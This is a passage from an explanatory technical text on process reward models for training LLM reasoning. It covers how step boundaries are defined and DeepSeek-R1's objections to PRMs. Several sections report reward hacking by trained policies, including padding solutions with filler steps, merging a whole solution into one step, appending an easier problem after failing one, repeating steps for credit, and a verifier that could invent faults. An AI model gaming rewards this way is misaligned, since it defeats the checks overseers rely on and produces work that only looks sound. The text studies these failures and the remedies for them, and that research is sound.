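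Even with the same rollouts, the form of the label affects a PRM's accuracy. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on success rates, and 63.3% when trained only on whether any rollout had succeeded. This 6.8-point gap is larger than most of the differences between step sizes, so a step size that works with one kind of label may not suit another.

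The best size also depends on what the score is for. A PRM used to find the first error must judge each step correctly, which favours steps long enough to measure reliably and short enough to contain at most one mistake. Reinforcement learning can use much noisier scores, which may be why very short segments worked in *Segment Policy Optimization* and SAPO. The training method can matter too. In StepWiser, longer chunks improved judges trained by reinforcement learning but made almost no difference to those trained by supervised learning, even though the solutions and the labelling rule were the same.

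## ScalePRM: models that change their step boundaries to earn reward

In the experiments on step size, researchers decided where each step ended. If a policy marks its own steps, as StepWiser's does, and its reward depends on them, it can get more reward by moving the boundaries without reasoning any better. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that some policies did this by splitting easy work into dozens of steps, and others by putting a whole solution into one.

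The main aim was to train a PRM without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each training solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. The PRM analyses each step, calls it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first learned to put tags around its steps by training on solutions to 113,000 problems. It then trained with GRPO on 17,000 more problems, making 16 attempts at each.

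### Four rewards from the same verdicts

Rahman and colleagues turned the PRM's verdicts into rewards in four ways. The table shows each one applied to the pens solution, assuming that the PRM rejects line 3 (36 − 9 = 25) and the solution as a whole but accepts the other three lines. Accuracy is the average on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Reward | Rule | Pens solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
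| Process-aware | 1 if the final verdict is "correct", otherwise 0 | 0 | 41.13% |
| Step-augmented | 40% share of correct steps, 60% final verdict | 0.30 | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | Process-aware credit, but only on steps whose own verdict agrees with it | Only line 3 loses credit | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | 80% process-aware credit, 20% credit from steps worth ±1 divided by the number of steps | Steps worth 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25 | 41.19% |

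Training on known answers instead of the PRM's verdicts gave 38%. Selective advantage's lead is small, since one AIME problem moves this average by 1.1 points if the policy answers each problem once. The average also depends on how it is measured, since the process-aware policy averages 45.1% on the same three tests in the paper's main results.

The response also had to contain exactly one answer tag and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer. Without these rules, a policy would fail the problem and then append a different one that it could solve, and the PRM would give the addition full marks. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The rules stopped this, but they don't limit the number of step tags.

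### Splitting easy work

If the PRM accepts $k$ of $n$ steps, and $y$ is 1 for a good final verdict and 0 for a bad one, the step-augmented reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The failed pens solution has three correct steps out of four, so its reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Adding six trivial steps, such as "Each pen costs £3", makes nine of ten correct and raises the reward to 0.36, even though the answer is still wrong.

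A gain of 0.06 from padding can matter because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the attempts at a problem and divides by their standard deviation. This is true even though a failed solution can never earn more than 0.40 and a successful one always earns at least 0.60. Suppose all 16 attempts fail, and the eight padded ones earn 0.36 while the others earn 0.30. After rescaling, the padded attempts get +1 and the others −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong under the process-aware reward. On a problem the policy can't solve, it may learn only to pad.

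The average number of steps rose steadily during training, along with the reward. One problem asks for the sum of all bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. The first five of the 39 did little more than introduce the notation. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before a later step rules it out. The shorter one doesn't make this mistake. If the PRM marks that step wrong, the reward falls by only 0.4/39, or about 0.01.

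Selective advantage led to even more splitting when Rahman and colleagues used it without a step penalty. Under selective advantage, a failed solution loses credit only on steps the PRM marks incorrect, and they found that the PRM marked few steps incorrect in very long solutions. A policy could therefore avoid most of this loss by writing more steps than the PRM could check reliably. The 44.0% presumably comes from a version with a step penalty.

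### Putting everything in one step

Without a step penalty, the global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy put its entire solution inside one pair of tags. A correct one-step solution gets 1 for its only step, while a correct four-step solution gets 0.25 for each step. Both solutions get a total reward of 1, so dividing the reward among steps doesn't by itself explain why the policy switched to a single step.

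The explanation is in the rescaling, which pools the steps from all the attempts. Take just those two solutions. Their five step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the single step becomes +2 and each of the four becomes −0.5. Each step's credit is the sum of its own rescaled reward and those of all later steps:

| Solution | Credit for each step |
|---|---|
| One correct step | +2 |
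| Four correct steps | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 |

The policy therefore learns to merge four sound steps into one. Both versions pass, so the process-aware part of the reward can't correct this. Merging is risky because a rejected one-step solution gets −1, but it raises the average reward if the PRM accepts most solutions.

### Step count matters without any gaming

Multiplying step scores favours solutions with fewer steps, as it does in best-of-N, even if no policy is exploiting the reward. The table compares multiplication with other ways of combining step scores, using one flawless solution divided into either ten or twenty steps that each score 0.98.

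| Way of combining the scores | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lowest score | 0.98 | 0.98 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the total favours fewer steps even though it is a sum.

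The two versions have the same average only because every step has the same score. If one step in each version scored 0, the averages would be 0.88 and 0.93, because a single low score lowers the average less when there are more steps. The step-augmented reward exposed this weakness.

### Earlier and parallel cases

Gao, Xu and colleagues reported padding before ScalePRM did, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a PRM's step scores added to a reward for the right answer, its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with only the reward for right answers instead raised accuracy to 30.6%.

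The policy had learned to add steps such as "ready" and "nothing", and eventually steps that were just a single emoji. The PRM gave these steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in one example, but the scores still added up to 146. A right answer was worth 5, so 25 filler steps at 0.20 each would earn as much.

*ProRL* (2026), a method for recommendation systems, includes a proof of why this happens. If a policy stops with probability $p$ after each step, and step $t$ earns $\mu_t$ on average, its expected total is

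$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mu_t (1-p)^{t-1}$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. If every $\mu_t$ is positive, a lower $p$ always gives a higher total, so training pushes the policy towards the maximum length however good or bad its steps are. The proposed remedy is to shift the step rewards so that they average zero. ScalePRM's global step reward shows that this isn't enough if the rewards already depend on the number of steps.

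Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also saw a policy reduce its solutions to a single, very long step. They had subtracted the average step reward of other solutions at every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. Subtracting a baseline per token instead avoided this. In another failure, the policy wrote no steps, only replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM rated these replies highly because its scores did not account for the lack of a solution after them.

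A model that writes critiques can pad them in much the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote far too many critiques when the reward counted how many human criticisms it matched, and it repeated identical critiques under a stricter measure.

### Taking the boundaries away from the policy

One remedy is to ignore the policy's formatting. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, reward correct solutions in which the policy's uncertainty falls early and stays low. They split finished solutions at double newlines for analysis, but switched to chunks of 50 tokens for reinforcement learning, because a policy that is still exploring can format its text irregularly. With $H_t$ as the average token entropy in chunk $t$ of $T$, the main part of the reward is

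$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{T \log 20} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(H_t, \dots, H_T)$$

Wei and colleagues were responding to unreliable formatting, not to a policy that exploited it, but a policy could easily have done so. Suppose the first half of a solution has an entropy of 1.0 and the second half 0.2. As two steps, the solution earns 0.80. If the policy could split the second half into five steps by adding blank lines, the same words would earn 0.89. With fixed chunks, blank lines alone wouldn't create extra steps. The policy could still add more low-entropy text, but a second factor lowers the reward for solutions longer than average.

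Fixed chunks suit this reward because it needs only an average entropy from each one, not a verdict on whether the chunk is correct.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) keeps meaningful steps but doesn't reward each one separately. Its method, TP-GRPO, merges neighbouring steps that are all judged correct, or all judged incorrect, into one "thought" and gives that thought a single reward. In a solution that reaches the right answer, each correct thought earns a fixed amount and each incorrect one loses the same amount. Splitting a correct passage into ten steps therefore earns nothing extra. Making a mistake on purpose and correcting it doesn't help either, because the penalty cancels the reward for the correction.

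Splitting text at punctuation gives less protection, because the policy still chooses the punctuation. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) rewards each sentence that agrees with a source text, and needed an added penalty based on information gain to limit reward hacking.

### Rewards that don't grow with the number of steps

A better remedy is to design the reward so that extra steps don't increase it. In a method called Delta, Gao and colleagues replace each step's score with the difference between it and the next one:

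$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last gets 0 because the reward for the final answer already covers it. The total telescopes to $r_1$, so solutions with two steps and two hundred steps have the same total if their first steps score the same. The policy can still gain reward by opening with a safe step, but never more than 1.

Their other method, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. Adding filler steps then can't raise the total reward, but merging steps may. With a threshold of 0.95, four steps scoring 0.90 each would receive a total reward of −0.20, while a single step with that score would receive −0.05.

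Using both methods prevented the collapse and raised accuracy on MATH to 31.4%. This was less than one percentage point above training on right answers alone, so the step scores added little.

Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest step score as the reward, so adding sound steps doesn't raise the reward. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. With the lowest score, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% on five tests, the same as when it was rewarded for right answers. The paper reports 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%. The policy still began to exploit the PRM after 270 updates. Giving the policy known answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the average to 53.3%, though nearly all of that gain came from one small test, AMC 2023.

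Ding and colleagues object that using only the lowest score discards the PRM's scores for the other steps. This is a real drawback if the PRM is meant to assign credit step by step. Delta keeps more of the information in those scores, because the credit for each step still depends on that step's own score.

### Penalising extra steps

A fixed penalty per step discourages filler only if it is larger than the score a filler step receives. With a penalty of 0.10, a meaningless step that scores 0.12 still adds 0.02 to the reward. When Gao and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to correct solutions, the padded versions could still receive higher rewards than the originals, even with a per-step penalty.

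*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps to collect partial credit. It penalises this repetition directly, subtracting 0.3 if the PRM finds a loop and the final answer is wrong. This does not penalise useful steps, but it depends on the PRM detecting the repetition.

If the penalty is too strong, the policy may merge steps instead of removing them. *Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) counts each paragraph as a step and subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every paragraph beyond the number in the shortest correct attempt. At first, this removed redundant work and shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions on MATH-500 from 4,053 tokens to 1,353, with accuracy almost unchanged at 92.0%. With further training, the policy began to combine separate steps in one paragraph, which reduces the penalty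 without removing any reasoning.

Before training, the number of paragraphs had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of reasoning steps counted by another model. As the policy learns to merge paragraphs, their number becomes a worse measure of the number of steps. Penalising tokens instead would remove the incentive to merge, but in Wu and colleagues' test it cut accuracy on MATH-500 to 64.2%.

Training therefore kept the paragraph penalty and ended once the solutions were no longer getting shorter. Raising the penalty to 0.1 per paragraph made the policy start merging paragraphs sooner, and its final solutions were longer than with the smaller penalty.

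## DeepSeek-R1's objection: does the difficulty of defining steps defeat process reward models?

DeepSeek avoided these problems by training its reasoning model R1 without a PRM. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has a short account of two approaches that failed, and PRMs are one of them. It calls PRMs "a reasonable method" but lists three limitations:

1. "It is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning."
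2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and human labelling is hard to scale up.
3. Using a model as the PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found PRMs good at choosing among finished responses and useful for guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning it found the benefits small compared with the extra computation. DeepSeek also warns that these failures don't prove that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. The paper gives no scores for the experiments and doesn't describe the PRM or its step boundaries, so readers can't tell how much the boundaries mattered.

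Nature published a later version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. The account of failed approaches is now in the supplementary information, but the wording of the three limitations is the same.

### Were step boundaries the real obstacle?

Of DeepSeek's objections to process reward models, only the difficulty of defining steps concerns segmentation, and DeepSeek limits that claim to fine steps in general reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to Lean proofs, whose grammar marks every tactic, and it is weaker for coarse steps such as paragraphs.

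Elsewhere, *DeepSeek-R1* cites only reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining as reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek rejected outcome reward models for the same reasons, even though they don't need step boundaries. It did use reward models that score whole responses for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. ScalePRM found that step boundaries can give a policy extra ways to exploit a reward, but a policy can exploit a reward model without them.

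DeepSeek also had a way of marking steps, which it used in its other failed approach, Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a solution piece by piece and explores several continuations of each piece. DeepSeek prompted the model to write tags that marked its reasoning steps. It attributes the failure to the huge number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a model to judge partial solutions, and doesn't cite the tags as a cause.

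There is more evidence that judging partial solutions was a real obstacle. According to the supplementary information, a model may revise or contradict its earlier work later in a long trace, which makes the final result hard to predict from the beginning. In the long pens trace, for example, the policy gets a price of £11 and then writes "Wait, that's not right."

One of DeepSeek's experiments fits this explanation. On MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common setting of λ = 0.95, where training relies partly on predictions made during the solution. At λ = 1.0, where the targets depend only on the final result, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO. This suggests that the intermediate predictions hurt performance. PPO makes these predictions at every token, so poorly chosen step boundaries can't have been the cause.

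R1-Zero, an early version of R1, was trained without a PRM. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that a correct solution to a maths or coding problem earned 1 and any other solution earned 0. With this reward and another for following the required format, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model can therefore make large gains on problems with checkable answers without a PRM. DeepSeek published no comparison that would show whether a good PRM would have added to those gains.

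*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a later textbook, omits the difficulty of defining steps from its account of why R1 used no PRM. It gives four reasons: checkable answers, reward hacking, GRPO's comparisons between solutions, and the risk that step rewards would stop a model from learning to correct itself. The last isn't among the three limitations DeepSeek lists. It is plausible, since a PRM might penalise the £11 guess and so discourage exploration, but the guide doesn't test it.

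### A negative result with clear steps

Liu, Dhole and colleagues also failed to make process rewards work (*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, 2025). They trained three small Qwen models on two sets of artificial problems. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of clues about other dishes. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. About half the problems can't be solved from the information given, and the model has to recognise this.

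The researchers divided solutions at sentence ends, at newlines, or at tags that the model wrote around each step. The step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, a program that checked intermediate values, or rules based on entropy. They also tried giving process rewards to the reasoning and outcome rewards to the answer, and mixing the two kinds of reward. None of these methods produced a useful training signal for any of the models on either set of problems.

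This is the strongest experimental support for DeepSeek's position because it covers several kinds of step and reward, but it is weak evidence that defining steps was the obstacle. For the price problems, the prompt told the model to find the price of exactly one dish in each tagged step and to state the dish and its price. It is hard to define a step more clearly, and the rewards still failed. Liu and colleagues blame the difficulty of designing a suitable reward for each step, and object that a reward for solving equations doesn't carry over to logic. They give no scores for these attempts, so some may have come closer to working.

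The problems may have been too hard for the models to learn from their own attempts. With ordinary GRPO, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price problem, which is right half the time. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%. Starting with easier problems instead raised it to 97.1%.

### Rough boundaries can still help

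One reply to DeepSeek is that a PRM doesn't need perfect steps. OmegaPRM learned from arbitrary runs of tokens and still improved a vote among solutions, and *AdaptiveStep*'s PRMs did about as well or better when they gave their scores at random positions. These results only partly answer the objection, because both tests involved choosing among finished solutions, which DeepSeek agrees PRMs do well.

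*Segment Policy Optimization* is more relevant because its arbitrary segments helped in reinforcement learning, though the gain on long reasoning was small when the model was allowed to write long answers. It also uses rollouts instead of a learned PRM, which avoids the reward hacking that DeepSeek feared.

Rough step boundaries seem riskier with a learned PRM. PRPO's policy collapsed when the reasoning was cut at random points, though the random cuts may not have been the only cause.

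### Steps from shared openings

GRPO can give different credit to different parts of a solution without any rule for dividing the text, according to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. Suppose it samples three solutions to the pens problem:

- **A** writes 12 × 3 = 36, takes off the £9 discount to get 36 − 9 = 27, and reaches £23.
- **B** is identical up to "36 − 9 =", then writes 25 and reaches £25.
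- **C** forgets the discount, writing 3 × 12 = 36 and 50 − 36 = 14.

Only A is right, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.33, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.47. Every token in A therefore gets +1.41, and every token in B and C gets −0.71.

A and B share their first 15 tokens. On each of these tokens, A's +1.41 and B's −0.71 act on the same probability, so they combine to +0.71. The effect is the same as giving each copy +0.35, which is the credit for a reward of 0.5, the average for A and B. GRPO therefore acts as though it had divided the solutions like this:

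| Text | Found in | Average reward | Credit per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "12" to "36 − 9 =" | A and B | 0.5 | +0.35 |
| From "27" to the end | A | 1 | +1.41 |
| From "25" to the end | B | 0 | −0.71 |
| The whole solution | C | 0 | −0.71 |

In general, if $m$ solutions share an opening and their average reward is $\bar{r}_m$, the credits on each shared token add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i = m\,\frac{\bar{r}_m - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

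where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the whole group. The average $\bar{r}_m$ is a Monte Carlo label for the shared opening, with the other solutions serving as rollouts.

In this example, the boundary falls just before the mistake, and B's correct opening gets a small net reward even though B is wrong. GRPO therefore treats correct work in a failed solution better than it appears to, as long as successful solutions begin with exactly the same text. C starts with the same multiplication as A and B but writes the numbers in the other order, so it shares no opening with them.

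The equivalence requires every token in the group to have equal weight and the policy to update only once on each batch of solutions. The original version of GRPO doesn't meet the first condition because it averages over each solution's tokens first, so if B were longer than A, B's penalty would have less effect on the shared tokens. DeepSeek-R1's training doesn't meet the second, because it split each batch of 8,192 outputs into 16 parts and updated the policy on each part in turn.

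The solutions must also share openings. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six solutions per problem, 99.8% of groups had such overlap, but the threshold is low, because a group counts if some of its solutions share even one token more than the whole group does. Overlap grew a great deal during training as the policy's solutions became more alike.

GRPO can also penalise the opening of the best solution when other solutions share it. Suppose three of six solutions earn 0.5 each, and the other three share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO penalises it once for each of the three solutions. Sullivan and Koller divide the credit on each token by the number of solutions that share it. This stops the opening from counting three times, but doesn't change whether GRPO rewards or penalises it.

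They tested this on a toy task in which a small model makes four left-or-right choices. The best path earned a reward of 1, the other paths with the same first choice earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. By the end of training, standard GRPO never produced the best path, while the corrected version produced it 75% of the time. On five maths tests, the correction raised the average score in three of four comparisons. In one of these, a small Qwen model's average rose from 53.9% to 57.4%.

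This answers part of DeepSeek's objection, since reinforcement learning can assign credit to parts of a solution without anyone defining a step. But it doesn't replace a PRM, because it doesn't produce a trained model that could score a new solution. Sullivan and Koller use the term more broadly, for any function that divides a solution and scores the parts. The method also needs checkable answers. And once a solution differs from all the others, the method treats the rest of it as one step, which could contain thousands of tokens in a long trace.

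### Tool calls and turns as steps

When a model uses tools, each action provides a natural boundary between steps. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence. Each step is one turn, which consists of reasoning followed by a search or a final answer.

The kind of turn also determines what to check. The first turn should ask a clear clinical question, and a search should find relevant evidence. Once the model has evidence, it should assess that evidence and apply it to the patient, and an answer turn should also review the decision. Clinicians helped write these criteria, and a language model judges each turn against the ones that apply to it. Training then compares the turn's score with scores for turns in similar situations and adds the result, with a small weight, to the credit for the final answer.

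The table shows average accuracy on seven medical tests. The last two columns are for models that first learned from DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions.

| Reinforcement learning | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, fine-tuned first | 4B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Final answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Final answer and process reward for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
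| Final answer and process reward for each turn | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Rewarding each turn did best in all four columns of the table. It beat final-answer training by an average of 5.8 points for the two models without fine-tuning, but by only one or two points for models that had been fine-tuned first. The 5.8 figure matches the paper's abstract, but the table doesn't support the 10.8% gain reported in the introduction. Rewarding the process for the whole attempt barely helped, and sometimes hurt, so the benefit seems to depend on giving credit to the right turn. Some of the benefit may also come from comparing turns only with others in similar situations, which the whole-attempt version doesn't do.

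These results are good evidence against the claim that process rewards can't help in reinforcement learning, at least for small models. They are weaker evidence about fine steps in general reasoning, because a single turn can contain a lot of reasoning. The pens problem, for example, needs no search, so the whole solution would be one turn, and the judge would again be scoring everything at once.

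### Judges that read the whole solution

A judge can also read a complete solution and report any mistakes, without anyone dividing it into steps first. This helps with long traces, because the judge can take into account that the policy later withdrew its £11 price. Some methods get part of this benefit while keeping fixed steps. For example, BiPRM, described in Zheng and colleagues' survey of PRMs, adds a second pass from right to left so that later steps can affect the scores of earlier ones.

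Ten months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek adopted whole-proof checking in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier to read a proof, describe its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They used that score as a reward for the model writing the proofs. Their reasons were that a right answer can come from faulty reasoning and that many proofs have no final number to check; they did not cite the difficulty of defining steps.

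This is process supervision without step boundaries, and it also relies on a learned reward model, which DeepSeek had avoided for reasoning tasks in R1. A verifier could hack the reward, earning it in full by giving a faulty proof the right score while inventing the faults, so the researchers added another check on whether the reported faults were real.

The Qwen team continued to train PRMs with fixed steps in 2025, and its main concern was the quality of rollout labels, not segmentation.

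Reading everything at once can make a judge less accurate, as *Graph of Verification* found with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Stronger models may have less need to read one paragraph at a time.

A single score for a proof also gives every token the same credit. To assign credit more precisely, training has to link the judge's report to particular words. If the judge reports that 36 − 9 is 27, not 25, a program can find the false equation and penalise only that. This in effect defines a step after the judge has found the mistake. An omission, such as a case missing from the proof, is harder to penalise because there is no faulty text.
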